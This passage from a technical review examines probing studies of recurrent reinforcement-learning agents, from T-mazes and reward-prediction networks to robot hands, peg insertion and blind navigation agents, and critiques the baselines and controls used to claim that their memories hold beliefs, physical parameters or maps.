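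No network in either deterministic T-Maze reached the maximum reward with less than about 5 bits. One bit is enough to act perfectly, so this threshold probably reflects the information needed to learn the Q-function. Lambrechts and colleagues note that the Q-function generally requires a richer summary of the history than the optimal policy does.

A supplementary experiment with the GRU largely rules out the possibility that the mutual information rises during training only because the agent starts to travel further. A beginner that bumps into walls visits fewer squares than an expert, so there is less to know about its position. Lambrechts and colleagues therefore measured the information on histories from policies that acted at random some or all of the time. A fully random policy produces the same kinds of histories at every stage of training, and the estimate still rose, although it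 was lower the more random the actions were.

### What a lower bound in bits leaves open

Mutual information, like the conditional information defined earlier, does not depend on format. Even a network with random weights should start close to the maximum, at least in the deterministic T-Maze, because different histories normally produce different activations. But those differences might be tiny, and a scoring network of limited size trained on 10,000 samples would miss many of them. The rise that Lambrechts and colleagues measured is therefore better understood as a rise in what their estimator could extract, which is close to the usable information that Xu and colleagues define.

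The bound also doesn't show whether the Q-learning networks can extract the same information as the estimator. The estimator had two hidden layers of 256 units each, while the networks computed their Q-value estimates from the top recurrent layer with a single linear layer. Because nobody altered the hidden states to see whether the actions changed, the results support at most a claim about estimation and provide no direct evidence that the networks use this information to choose actions.

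### Variables that have no effect on reward

Lambrechts and colleagues tested whether the networks also store useless information by adding one or four extra variables to the T-Maze and Mountain Hike. Each extra variable drifted at random and affected nothing else, but the agent received a noisy reading of it at every step.

As training went on, the hidden states carried more information about the belief over relevant variables and generally less about the belief over irrelevant ones. In the T-Maze, both trends continued long after the GRU had reached the optimal policy. The exception was the BRC in the T-Maze. With one irrelevant variable, its information about that variable did not fall. With four irrelevant variables, its information about the relevant ones did not rise either, and it failed to earn a high reward.

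The fall is stronger evidence than the rise, because a general improvement in memory would have increased both measures. But with four irrelevant variables in the T-Maze, the GRU still had more information about them than about the maze at the end of training. One reason is that drifting variables have more entropy. Another is that the latest reading alone reveals much of the belief. The drift and the reading noise both have variance 1, so once the belief's variance settles, the best estimate is 0.62 times the new reading plus 0.38 times the old estimate. A network can therefore get most of this information from the current observation without any memory, and the study had no baseline for how much that observation reveals by itself.

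### Networks that only predict reward

A linear probe is a stricter test of format. Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023, *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*) applied one to networks that learned to predict reward in simulated conditioning experiments. These networks are closely related to recurrent policies but are not policies themselves, because they choose no actions.

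The main task comes from an experiment on mice by Starkweather and colleagues (2017). An odour signals that a reward, a drop of liquid, will arrive 6 to 14 time steps later, where each step is 200 milliseconds. The next odour comes at least 10 steps after the reward. In Task 1, the reward always arrives. In Task 2, it fails to arrive on 10% of trials, and there is no signal that it has been omitted.

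In Task 2, the belief has to change even when no new event occurs. When the odour appears, the probability that no reward is coming is 0.10. Under Bayes' rule, it rises to about 0.21 after ten steps without a reward, 0.46 after twelve, 0.70 after thirteen and 1 after fourteen. Because the absence of a reward is evidence in this task, tracking the belief is not internal simulation in the strict sense. The full belief covers 25 states, each defined by the phase of the trial and the time spent in it.

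Each network was a GRU with 50 units that received the odour and reward signals and output an estimate $\hat V_t$ of discounted future reward. Training reduced the square of the prediction error

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma \hat V_{t+1} - \hat V_t,$$

which compares the current estimate with the reward just received plus the next estimate, discounted by $\gamma = 0.93$. Nothing in this objective mentions beliefs. After training, the networks' prediction errors were nearly identical to those of a model that used the exact belief. In both, a late reward caused a smaller error than an early one in Task 1 and a larger one in Task 2, which is also how dopamine activity in the mice had behaved.

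Hennig and colleagues trained 12 networks on each task. They then fitted a linear map from the 50 activations to the 25 probabilities and scored it on a separate session. Before fitting, they added a little noise to every unit so that the map could not rely on tiny differences between activations.

| | Trained networks, $R^2$ | Same networks before training, $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
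| Task 2 | 0.67 | 0.41 |

A second probe predicted the true state instead of the belief. On trained networks, its accuracy was close to the maximum possible from the exact belief and far higher than on untrained networks.

So training made the activations more belief-like, but more than half of the linear score was already present before training. In another experiment, Hennig and colleagues scaled up the random recurrent weights of echo state networks, which made the response to each odour last longer. With suitable scaling, these networks predicted reward nearly as well as fully trained ones, and linear probes could read beliefs and states from them too. The strength of an untrained-network control therefore depends on its initial weights, and better ones might have narrowed the gaps in the table.

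### Comparing how activity changes

Hennig and colleagues found a clearer difference in how the activity changed over time. A belief that the animal is in the pause between trials is a fixed point, meaning that it stays the same until an input arrives. An odour moves the belief away from this point. In Task 2, it must have returned 15 steps later, because any reward would have come by then. A reward moves the belief away for about 10 steps, the minimum length of the pause.

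They tested the networks in the same way, starting each one at its fixed point, presenting an odour or a reward, and counting the steps until its activity returned. In every trained network, the response to an odour lasted longer than the response to a reward, as it does for the belief. Every Task 1 network also took longer to return after an odour than any Task 2 network. This makes sense because Task 1 never omits the reward, so training never required a network's activity to return after an odour without one. The best random networks took about 200 steps to return after either signal, with no difference on average.

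This test separated trained networks from random ones more reliably than the linear probe did. But it is a coarse test, because a network could pass by responding longer to odours than to rewards while getting every probability in between wrong.

Another task, based on an experiment by Babayan and colleagues (2018), required memory across trials. Rewards were small or large in blocks of five trials, and only the rewards revealed the block type. The exact belief has a separate fixed point for each type. The trained networks matched this only for the pause lengths that occurred in training. Their activity settled into two separate states, but drifted back to a single one if a pause went on long enough.

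In Task 2, a network with only two units was enough to reproduce the belief model's prediction errors. Beliefs were much harder to decode from small networks, partly because a linear map from two activations can reproduce at most two independent patterns of variation among the belief's 25 probabilities. But the two-unit networks still show that the task doesn't require the full belief. Future reward is a weighted sum of the 25 probabilities, and a network can get that sum right without representing each probability separately. The linear score also rose with size in untrained networks, so some of the improvement in larger networks comes from giving the probe more activations.

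### Matching in both directions

A probe that maps hidden states to beliefs can succeed even if the network has different hidden states for histories that lead to the same belief. In a two-armed bandit, for example, an agent repeatedly chooses between two slot machines with unknown odds. The belief depends only on how often each machine has paid out and failed to pay. If a network also encodes the order of the outcomes, a probe would still recover the belief from its hidden state, but the belief would not determine the hidden state.

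In *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025) trained one network to translate hidden states into beliefs and another to translate beliefs into hidden states, a method that Mikulik and colleagues had applied to bandits in 2020. For the two to count as equivalent, each translation must be close to its target, and the agent must earn about as much reward when it acts on the translated state. Mikulik and colleagues had found that agents trained on reward alone played almost optimally, but that their hidden states were not equivalent to the beliefs, probably because different hidden states corresponded to the same belief.

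Kuo and colleagues compared agents trained on reward alone with agents whose memory learned to predict upcoming observations and rewards, while a separate network learned to act. The predictive memories matched the exact belief better across a range of small tasks, even where both kinds of agent acted optimally. In tasks where an agent must first give up reward to get information, only the predictive agents learned the optimal policy. Training on reward alone can therefore produce optimal behaviour without a compact belief, so an experimenter who wants one may have to train for prediction.

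*Echo of Bayes*, a 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper, hypothesises that learned memories implement approximate Bayesian inference. It reports that probes on trained recurrent networks could reconstruct beliefs closely matching the true ones in two environments. This is good evidence that the information is present in a readable form, but the inference hypothesis needs more support because Hennig and colleagues could also read beliefs from networks with random recurrent weights.

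### When a linear memory can hold the belief

Some recent recurrent policies use a linear memory, which multiplies the old hidden state by a matrix and adds a function of the new input. Such memories train quickly and do well on partially observable tasks. This is surprising, because the belief update is nonlinear. Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, explain it by taking logarithms. Let $w_k$ be the logarithm of the belief at step $k$, leaving out the rescaling that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The update becomes

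$$w_k = \log\left(T e^{w_{k-1}}\right) + \log O(o_k \mid \cdot).$$

Only the first term is nonlinear. If each state leads to exactly one other state, and no two lead to the same one, $T$ just rearranges the entries of the belief. The logarithm and exponential then cancel, leaving $w_k = T w_{k-1} + \log O(o_k \mid \cdot)$, which is linear.

The earlier example of a ball moving left or right shows the difference. If the ball never turns round, each "left" reading from a sensor that is right 80% of the time multiplies the odds that the ball is moving left by 4, which adds $\log 4$ to the log odds. Two such readings give odds of 16 to 1, a probability of 0.94. If the ball reverses 10% of the time, the same two readings give a probability of only 0.92. A linear update cannot exactly reproduce this correction for possible reversals.

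The exact result requires a finite number of states and deterministic transitions. If several states can lead to the same one, the memory also needs a window of recent observations as input. When the agent's actions affect the environment, the matrix must change with the action, and the theorem covers only actions that never merge two states. A wall breaks this condition, because a step toward it leaves an agent beside the wall and an agent one square further back on the same square.

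For environments that are deterministic apart from rare deviations of probability proportional to $\varepsilon$, Zhao and colleagues construct an approximate filter that discounts old evidence:

$$w_k = (1-\delta)\,P\,w_{k-1} + \delta \log O(o_k \mid \cdot).$$

Here $P$ permutes the states as the environment usually does, and $\delta$ sets how quickly the filter forgets. With a suitable $\delta$, the long-run probability that the filter's top-ranked state is wrong shrinks at the rate $\varepsilon \log(1/\varepsilon)$, the same rate as for the exact belief. The proof assumes that every observation is possible in every state that recurs, and that sequences of observations eventually distinguish those states. It guarantees nothing about the accuracy of the filter's confidence, which an agent also needs when deciding whether to stop and look for a landmark.

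Zhao and colleagues built these filters by hand and did not look for them inside trained networks. They tested the filters as memories in RingWorld, a game with 12 positions on a ring in which the agent sees only which of four beacons seems strongest. Policies that received the exact belief earned the most reward. Policies that received its unscaled logarithms learned slowly and erratically because the values kept falling further below zero, even though they contain enough information to compute the belief. Their own filter stayed within bounds and did well. A standard linear memory trained from scratch did worse than both the filter and the exact belief, even with 256 units instead of 12.

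The theory also suggests probing for logarithms as well as probabilities. Two more "left" readings from the ball that never turns would double the logarithm of the odds, from 2.8 to 5.5, but raise the probability only from 0.94 to 0.996. If a network stores logarithms, a linear map to the probabilities will fit poorly. A probe that predicts the true state through a softmax can still recover the belief exactly, because the softmax exponentiates the probe's sums and rescales them. The results of Hennig and colleagues fit this pattern. Their state probe came close to its ceiling, while the linear map explained only about two thirds of the variance. They did not test for logarithms, but regressing the hidden state on both logarithms and probabilities would be easy in a small task.

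## Robots that infer size, mass and contact from their own movements

When a robot hand learns to turn a cube in simulation, a probe can be trained to predict the cube's true size and mass, which the simulator supplies, even though nobody can compute an exact belief for this task. These quantities vary because of domain randomisation, a common training method in which developers draw masses, friction, motor strength and other properties at random for each simulated episode. They do this so that the policy will also work on a real robot, whose physics no simulator matches exactly.

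### Why random physics rewards identification

Suppose a robot must push an object so that it accelerates at 1 m/s². This takes a force in newtons equal to the object's mass $m$ in kilograms, and the penalty is the squared error in the force. If every object has a mass of 1 kg, a policy without memory can learn to push with 1 newton and never be wrong. If masses vary evenly between 0.5 and 1.5 kg, 1 newton is still the best single choice, but the average penalty is 1/12. A policy with memory can avoid most of this penalty, because a push with force $F$ reveals the mass:

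$$m = \frac{F\,\Delta t^2}{x_{t+1} - 2x_t + x_{t-1}}.$$

The formula needs the force and three successive positions, so a policy cannot work out mass from a single observation. Mass also stays the same for the whole episode, so one good estimate improves every later push.

In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) trained a robot hand to turn a block. They chose an LSTM because they expected the first few steps of an episode to reveal things such as the block's weight or how fast the index finger could move.

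*RAPTOR* (Eschmann, Albani and Loianno, 2025) explains why a policy without memory has to fly quadrotors, small aircraft with four propellers, cautiously. In a situation that would make a weak quadrotor crash, the policy must take the action that saves the weak one, even when it is flying an agile one. The paper's recurrent policy has only 2,084 parameters and learned by imitating 1,000 teachers, each trained on a different simulated quadrotor. It adapts within milliseconds to quadrotors not seen in training. Eschmann and colleagues expect such a policy to infer only what affects its control of the aircraft. Doubling both mass and thrust leaves the aircraft's acceleration unchanged, so the policy has reason to track the ratio of thrust to weight but not the mass. A probe for mass alone could therefore fail even if the policy had inferred everything it needed to fly the aircraft.

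Other methods use the true physical quantities during training. *Dynamics Are Learned, Not Told* (2026) contrasts methods that infer the dynamics from interaction alone with Rapid Motor Adaptation, which uses the true mass and friction as training signals. *Robust In-Hand Manipulation via Priors in Reinforcement Learning and Mechanical Design* (2026) first trains a teacher policy that receives a compressed code of the object's mass, friction and size, while the student policy that runs on the real hand has only its joint history. If training supplies these quantities, a successful probe is weaker evidence about what a policy learns from reward.

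### Reading a cube's size from a robot hand's memory

Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI ran the best-known probing experiment of this kind in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019). They trained two LSTM policies entirely in simulation to control a five-fingered hand, one to turn a block to target orientations and the other to manipulate a Rubik's Cube. Neither policy received the object's size or mass. Training began with a single value for each physical parameter and widened a parameter's range whenever the policy performed well enough at the edge of that range.

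The probe took as input $h + c$, the sum of the LSTM's output and cell vectors, and predicted whether a parameter was above or below a fixed "average" value. It had one hidden layer of 64 units. Akkaya and colleagues recorded the LSTM's memory at steps 1, 30, 60 and 120, with 0.08 seconds per step. They tested the probe on new environments with freshly drawn parameter values, so it couldn't rely on recognising a training environment. Comparing states from the same step also removed elapsed time as a clue.

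Accuracy was close to chance at step 1. It then rose quickly to over 80% for the cube's size but stayed between 50% and 60% for its mass.

Another probe divided the range of sizes into eight equal bins and predicted a probability for each. A uniform guess over eight bins has an entropy of 3 bits. The entropy of the probe's output fell by about 0.9 bits in under 5 seconds, roughly the time the hand needed for its first flip of the cube. It settled near 2 bits, equivalent to a uniform guess over four bins.

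Akkaya and colleagues take this plateau as a sign that the policies store only what they need to act optimally. But 2 bits may be the lowest uncertainty possible with any memory, because the simulator adds noise to the positions that the policy observes, and some of that noise is constant throughout an episode, so longer observation does not average it out. The entropy of the probe's output also measures the probe's confidence, not its accuracy. The probe's cross-entropy on the test environments, which penalises confident mistakes, would have given an upper limit on the uncertainty about size that remains once the memory is known.

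They also probed four block policies whose training environments differed in breadth. They measured breadth by taking the logarithm of the width of each parameter's range and averaging across parameters.

| Policy | Breadth | Training time | Accuracy for size at step 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | −0.881 | 0.64 days | 0.68 |
| Medium | −0.135 | 4.37 days | 0.75 |
| Large | 0.126 | 13.76 days | 0.79 |
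| XL | 0.305 | not given | 0.83 |

This fits their hypothesis that varied training environments teach a policy to identify the one it is in. However, the first three policies are snapshots from a single training run, so the broader ones also trained for longer. It is also unclear from the paper whether all four policies were tested on the same range of sizes. If each was tested on its own training range, the test became easier as the range widened, because fewer blocks were close to the dividing line. With a Gaussian estimation error of fixed size, making the range 2.4 times as wide would by itself raise accuracy from 0.68 to 0.83. Judging from the breadth figures, the XL policy's ranges were about 3.3 times as wide as the Small policy's, on a geometric average over all parameters.

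The paper reports no observation baseline, which matters especially for size. Both policies receive the positions of the fingertips and the object's centre. Once the fingers grip the object, their distance from its centre depends on its size, so a single observation may be enough for a rough estimate. The chance-level accuracy at step 1 does not rule this out, since the hand may not yet have a grip. The paper also has no untrained-network control, and an LSTM with random weights could retain those positions. The probe therefore shows that the memory contains information about size, but not that the policy combined observations to obtain it.

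### Why mass was harder to decode

Akkaya and colleagues suggest that size was easier to decode than mass because it has more effect on how difficult it is to rotate a face. They also found more information about mass in the block policy than in the Rubik's Cube policy. They argue that mass matters more to the block policy, which tosses the block to flip it and has to avoid using too much force, than to the Rubik's Cube policy, which moves deliberately to keep the faces aligned.

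Tossing an object also provides better evidence about its mass than slow handling, so the same result could arise even if mass were equally useful in both tasks. *Poke and Strike* (2025), which trains robots to explore objects before acting on them, notes that the best motions for a task may differ from the most informative ones. Mass is also difficult to infer from the hand's observations, which don't include forces, joint angles or previous actions. Motor strength varied between training episodes, so an object could move sluggishly because it was heavy or because the fingers were weak.

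The paper does not report the window ceiling for mass, which would help to separate these explanations. If a strong predictor trained on the raw observations and actions could recover the mass, then the evidence was available and the policy failed to retain it in a form the probe could read. If the predictor failed too, the observations and actions may have contained little information about mass. The paper also does not report a test that changes the mass alone and measures how performance changes, which would show whether mass matters to the task.

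Another, simpler problem with comparing the two tasks is that a probe could score above 50% by always answering "heavy". Akkaya and colleagues describe drawing each parameter uniformly from its range, and the cutoff between "light" and "heavy" is below the middle of both mass ranges.

| Task | Range of mass | Dividing value | Score for always answering "heavy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block | 23–179 g | 78.0 g | 65% |
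| Rubik's Cube | 36–158 g | 90.2 g | 56% |

If the test data followed these ranges, an accuracy of 50% to 60% is weak evidence that either memory contained any information about mass. Accuracy could also be higher for the block than for the Rubik's Cube even if the policies did not differ in what they had inferred. Even a real difference might reflect the block's wider range, since its heaviest version had 7.8 times the mass of its lightest, compared with 4.4 times for the cube. The dividing values for size are close to the middle of their ranges, so this problem barely affects that result.

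### Erasing the memory and changing the physics

Akkaya and colleagues also tested whether the Rubik's Cube policy depends on its memory. They ran 10,000 simulated trials of up to 50 cube flips each and measured the time and failure rate for each flip. Without any interference, the average time fell by about 1.6 seconds after the first flip, to roughly 4 seconds. They averaged times only over trials that reached 50 flips, because otherwise the harder environments would have dropped out and even a policy that learned nothing would have seemed to speed up.

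In one test, the researchers reset the hidden state after the 10th and 30th flips. The policy immediately slowed down, though much less than at the start of a trial, and then recovered. It almost never dropped the cube. The researchers attribute this to the cube already being in a good position in the hand. The slowdown shows that the policy uses its memory, but not that the lost information concerned size or any other physical property, because a reset erases everything in memory, including any information about how the cube is moving at that moment.

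In another test, they left the hidden state alone and drew new values for all the randomised parameters. The policy again slowed down and recovered, but it failed more often than after a reset. They attribute this to the policy still acting in ways that suited the old physics. This is better evidence that the hidden state holds something specific to the environment, since the new physics came from the same distribution as the old and should be no harder on average. But a sudden change mid-grasp might cause drops whatever the hidden state contains. Changing the physics and resetting the hidden state together would help measure that effect. If outdated information causes the extra failures, erasing it should reduce them.

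Akkaya and colleagues also disabled a randomly chosen joint partway through the trial. Failures jumped and then gradually became rarer, but the policy never did quite as well as in trials where the joint was broken from the start. The researchers suggest that the policy's memory may have "locked in" information from before the break, or that the policy may have had less time to learn about the broken joint. Probing for which joint was broken could help decide between these explanations, but the paper reports no such probe.

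### Inserting a peg without sight or touch sensors

A more recent study includes some of the missing controls for its probe and changes the memory without erasing it. In *Blind Precise Assembly*, Bronars, Park and colleagues (2026) trained robot arms to insert pegs into holes, mesh gears and thread nuts without cameras, force sensors or touch sensors. The robot isn't given the hole's position or its exact grip on the peg, so it must infer both by pressing the peg against the surface and sensing how its joints respond. On a real arm, the peg policy succeeded in 173 of 237 trials (73%).

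The policy is not recurrent. At each step, a convolutional network compresses the last 30 observations, which cover 0.6 seconds, into a code $z_t$ of 32 numbers. A second network chooses the action from $z_t$ and the current observation $o_t$. The code can therefore reflect an event from more than 0.6 seconds ago only if the event left traces in the last 30 observations.

The encoder was trained on contact labels as well as reward. The simulator labelled points on the edge of the peg as free, touching or inside the hole, and training adjusted the encoder so that a small decoder could predict these labels from $z_t$. Policies trained without the labels still learned all three tasks, but needed 2.7 to 5.1 times as much experience to reach 90% success. Because the probed policies were trained with the labels, their results do not show that reward alone produces a readable code for contact.

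Bronars and colleagues divided each task into seven modes. In the peg task, the peg is lifted, beside the plate, searching far from the hole, searching near it, partly inserted, fully inside and moving, or fully inside but stuck. They trained linear probes to identify the mode from the code in half of the simulated worlds and tested them in the other half. They report balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for the seven modes, so chance is 14%.

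| Task | From the history code | From the current observation | From a random encoder's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peg | 70% | 56% | 33% |
| Gear | 61% | 41% | 29% |
| Nut | 73% | 64% | 46% |

The random encoder is a weak control. It scored lower than the current observation even though that observation was among its inputs, presumably because it compresses them, from 990 numbers to 32 in the peg task. The gap of 9 to 20 points between the history code and the current observation is more informative. It could understate memory, because the observation includes the previous action, which the policy chose partly from its earlier history. It could also overstate memory, because Bronars and colleagues report no nonlinear baseline.

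The peg probe correctly classified lifted, moving and stuck pegs 84% to 90% of the time. It was less accurate on distance to the hole, classifying near as far in 26% of cases and far as near in 19%.

Bronars and colleagues then applied the probe from simulation to 30 further trials on the real robot. It correctly labelled 62% of the states in which the peg was inside the hole, compared with 100% in simulation from the same starting states. The labels used to score the probe on the real robot are unreliable because the peg slips in the gripper. At the end of successful trials, the estimated position of the peg was typically 6.6 mm from where it had to be. However, the peg was known to be in the hole in the final state of the 24 successful trials, and the probe labelled 17 of these states (71%) as inside. The probe therefore lost accuracy on the real robot even when the correct label was certain.

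To find out whether the policy uses the code, they kept each state's current observation and replaced its code with one from another state. Let $\pi(o, z)$ be the action for observation $o$ and code $z$. For a state $i$ in mode $A$ that receives the code of a state $j$ in mode $B$, the test measures

$$R_{AB} = \frac{\text{average of } \lVert \pi(o_i, z_j) - \pi(o_i, z_i) \rVert \text{ with } j \text{ in } B}{\text{average of the same quantity with } j \text{ in } A}.$$

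A ratio of 1 means a code from another mode changes the action no more than a different code from the same mode. For the peg, swaps between searching and being inside the hole gave ratios of 1.4 to 1.9, while swaps between near and far search gave 0.99 to 1.11. The policy therefore acts much the same way whether its code comes from near the hole or far from it, two cases the probe also distinguished poorly. The gear and nut policies were similar, with ratios of 1.3 to 3.0 between searching and engaged states and close to 1 between near and far.

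This is direct evidence that the history code affects the policy's actions, and it is more specific than a reset. But a swap replaces all 32 numbers. States in different modes also differ in the arm's recent motion, and the action may depend on that difference instead of contact. Some combinations, such as a searching observation with an inside code, may never occur in normal operation and could cause unusual actions. The ratio also measures only how much the action changes, not whether the new action suits the new mode. A more precise test would alter only the part of $z_t$ that the probe reads as "inside" and check whether the robot starts pushing the peg down.

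*Interpreting Control Latents for System Identification via Conditional Flow Matching* (2026) decodes physical parameters from the code that a control policy receives, puts them into a conventional controller, and compares that controller's motor commands with the policy's over the same recorded movement. A close match would show that the decoded parameters can account for the policy's commands, although the policy might still compute those commands in another way.

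## Blind navigation agents and the maps in their memory

The layout of a house takes far more numbers to describe than the size of a cube, and a blind agent can discover that layout only by moving around and bumping into things. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained blind agents and tested whether their memories came to contain maps. They define a map as a representation of space that enables intelligent navigation, such as taking shortcuts.

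The agents moved through 3D scans of real buildings in a simulator. In each episode, an agent started at a random place and had to reach a goal given as coordinates, such as "5 m north, 2 m west". It could move forward 0.25 m, turn 10° left or right, or stop, and it succeeded if it stopped within 0.2 m of the goal in at most 2,000 steps. Wijmans and colleagues used 483 buildings for training and 18 others for testing.

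### What a blind agent observes

At each step the agent receives:

- the goal's coordinates, relative to the starting point
- its own position and heading, also relative to the start
- its distance to the goal, capped at 0.5 m, which helps it learn when to stop
- its previous action

The agent's position and heading readings contain no noise, so it needs no memory to know where it is. But it has no camera, touch sensor or collision sensor, so it does need memory to know about walls. Suppose an agent moves forward from 1.75 m to 2.00 m, then tries to move forward again and hits a wall head-on. After both moves it observes the same position (2.00 m), heading and previous action ("forward"), so only an agent that remembers its earlier position can tell that the second move failed. The current observation contains no information about walls elsewhere in the building.

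The policy is an LSTM with three layers of 512 units, so its hidden state, $h$ and $c$ together, has 3,072 numbers. The reward at each step is how much the shortest walkable route to the goal has shortened, minus a penalty of 0.001, with a bonus of 2.5 for success. The reward therefore depends on the walls, but the network never receives it, and the tests don't use it.

The agents reached the goal in 95.1% of test episodes. Wijmans and colleagues also measured path efficiency, the length of the shortest route divided by the distance travelled, with failures counting as zero. They compared the agents with a "Bug" algorithm, which heads straight for the goal and follows any wall it meets until it gets past. Their version used an oracle to choose whether to turn left or right at each wall.

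| Navigator | Success | Path efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Blind agent | 95.1% | 62.9% |
| Bug algorithm with oracle | 100% | 46.0% |
| Agent with depth camera, from earlier work | 94.0% | 83.0% |

The blind agents also spent most of their time near walls. This habit disappeared when the researchers trained agents in a single building with fixed coordinates. Those agents learned the shortest routes but never succeeded in a new building. They could store the layout in their weights, whereas an agent in an unfamiliar building has to learn the layout during the episode and keep it in the hidden state.

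### How many steps the agent needs to remember

Wijmans and colleagues measured how much history the agents need by limiting them to the last $k$ observations. With $k = 1$, the agents almost never succeeded. This is unsurprising because every test route is at least 10% longer than the straight line to the goal, and an agent without memory can't tell when it is stuck. Performance kept improving until $k$ reached about 1,000, or an average of 89.1 m of travel.

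The improvement over such a long range shows that the agents depend on more than the last few collisions. The figure of 1,000 is less certain, because the agents had not trained with truncated memories. Wijmans and colleagues therefore trained other agents with a limited memory from the start. These did better than the truncated agents, but even with 256 steps, the longest memory that was practical to train, they did not match an agent with unlimited memory. Training with longer memories may have caused some of this shortfall, since performance did not rise steadily with memory length. The researchers suspect that the method made the training batches too large.

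### Detecting collisions

A linear probe on the hidden state identified with 98% accuracy whether the last action had caused a collision. Wijmans and colleagues then retrained the probe with a penalty that pushes most weights towards zero, and kept the ten units with the largest weights, which were enough for 96% accuracy. When they plotted the activity of these units in two dimensions, it formed four clusters, one each for collisions, successful forward moves, left turns and right turns.

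The paper compares the collision probe's 98% accuracy with the 50% expected from random guessing, which is too easy a baseline. Turns never count as collisions, and the observation includes the previous action, so a probe given only the current observation could classify every turn correctly. The paper doesn't report the accuracy of such a probe or the share of steps that end in a collision.

Even so, this is better evidence of estimation than a velocity probe in ordinary Pong would be. A successful forward move changes the agent's position by 0.25 m in the direction it is facing, while a head-on collision leaves the position unchanged. No fixed weighted sum of the two positions and the sine and cosine of the heading can separate these cases for every direction. A linear probe therefore can't detect collisions from a record of past inputs alone, so the network must have done some of the computation.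 But an untrained LSTM also combines its inputs nonlinearly, and the paper reports no untrained-network control for this probe.

### Transplanting a memory

Detecting a collision requires memory of only one earlier position. To test whether the hidden state also contains the layout of the building, Wijmans and colleagues gave one agent's memory to another. The first agent walked from a start S to a goal T. A second agent with the same architecture then started at S with the first agent's final hidden state instead of an empty one, and had to reach T. They trained the second agent to navigate with such memories and tested it in buildings that neither agent had seen in training.

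Path efficiency rose from 62.9% for the first agent to 85.0% for the second. Not all of this gain came from the memory. Second agents that began with an empty memory, or with the memory of an untrained network led along the same path, scored about 13 points lower than those with a trained memory, but still about 9 points higher than the first agent. About 3 of those 9 points arise because the test excludes the 5% of episodes in which the first agent failed, and its average on the remaining episodes is about 66%. The controls are a fairer baseline than the first agent, and the 13-point difference is still a large effect.

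The transplanted memory helped just as much when the second agent had to go back from T to S. A list of the first agent's actions would not have helped much with that. The second agents also left out many of the first agents' detours. Of 216 hand-labelled episodes, 62% contained at least one detour, and the average detour took 101 steps.

Wijmans and colleagues also argue that the second agents crossed ground the first had never visited. In episodes where the first agent took an inefficient route, the second agent's path from S to T was on average 0.32 m from the nearest point of the first agent's path, and 0.55 m on the way back. These distances are only one or two forward steps. The paper gives no equivalent figures for the control agents, which had to find their own way and so probably covered new ground too. The evidence that the second agents removed detours is much stronger, because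 the researchers compared them with both controls.

A memory of the route with its loops cut out could explain most of these results. Wijmans and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that a classic "cognitive map" should let an animal reach a goal from any starting point, and that their results don't fully meet this definition. Sending the second agent to a third place, near the first agent's path but away from both S and T, would be a stricter test.

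In a further experiment, the second agent received no position or heading readings. Using only the transplanted memory and its own previous actions, it still often completed routes of up to 5 m. This resembles internal simulation, because the agent has to track its position without readings. But the researchers trained the second agent for this task, with an extra reward for turning in the right direction, so the first agent may lack this ability. The result shows that the first agent's memory contains enough information about the route to support short trips.

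### Drawing a floor plan from the memory

Wijmans and colleagues next trained a decoder to turn the agent's final hidden state into a floor plan, a grid of 96 × 96 squares marked as walkable or not. They scored it only on places within 2.5 m of the agent's path, in buildings that neither the agent nor the decoder had seen. They used intersection over union, the area where the predicted and true regions overlap divided by the area that either covers. Trained agents averaged 32.5%, and an untrained network that had followed the same paths averaged 12.5%. If the two regions are equally large, these scores mean that about 49% and 22% of the predicted region is correct.

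The agent's memory can't be the only source of these plans. When an agent walked along one wall, the decoder often drew a second, parallel wall, as in a corridor, although the agent had never touched that wall. The decoder had learned from its training buildings that walls often come in such pairs. Wijmans and colleagues describe the memory as necessary but not sufficient for predicting unvisited places.

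The difference of 20 points must come from the memories, because the decoder for the untrained network could learn the same facts about buildings. But training may have improved only the memory's record of the route. The decoder could combine this better record with what it had learned about buildings to draw a better plan, even if the agent had inferred nothing about rooms or corridors. The missing control is a decoder that receives the raw positions and actions of the whole episode. If its plans were at least as good as those from the hidden state, the result would support only the claim about storage.

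The decoder is also far from the simple function that Li and colleagues require in their definition of a world model. Its first two layers alone have about 3.9 million weights, and several convolutional layers follow. It shows that a large network can extract information about the layout from the hidden state. No experiment in the paper changes the map in an agent's memory, for example by adding a wall, to see whether the agent walks around it. Truncation shows that the agents use their history, but it is still an inference that they navigate by the layout information in their memory.

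### Detours that are hard to decode

If the memory held a complete map, it would include dead ends. To test this, Wijmans and colleagues trained decoders to predict where the agent had been up to 256 steps earlier. Their average error for positions 100 steps back was 1.0 m, compared with 3.2 m for decoders given a hidden state from an unrelated episode. The decoders were noticeably less accurate for positions on detours. Wijmans and colleagues conclude that the agents forget detours and keep only what is relevant to reaching the goal, which would also help explain why a transplanted memory leads to a shorter route.

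This explanation is plausible, but the agent's past positions are also harder to guess on detours. The current observation shows where the agent is relative to its start, and an agent on a fairly direct route was probably somewhere between its start and its current position 100 steps ago. A decoder can therefore predict direct stretches even if the memory contains nothing about them, but the same guess fails on a detour, so comparing detours with other stretches doesn't isolate forgetting. The researchers could have isolated it by running the same decoders on the current observation alone and on an untrained network's memory. If the trained memory's advantage over both shrank on detours, the case for selective forgetting would be much stronger.

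### Agents with depth cameras

Wijmans and colleagues also tried to decode floor plans from an agent with a depth camera, which measures the distance to visible surfaces. This agent had more information about the building than a blind one, but the results were inconclusive.

| Measure | Trained agent | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Intersection over union | 40.1% | 42.9% |
| Balanced accuracy | 61.8% | 53.1% |

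A decoder that gives the same answer for every square scores 50% on balanced accuracy. Intersection over union has no such fixed baseline. If 43% of the squares were walkable, a decoder that marked every square as walkable would score 43%. The untrained network's two scores are close to this pattern, although the paper doesn't report the share of walkable squares. Balanced accuracy is therefore probably the better guide, and it suggests that the trained memory contained some information about the layout. Some of that information may have come from the last camera image, which shows the nearest walls.

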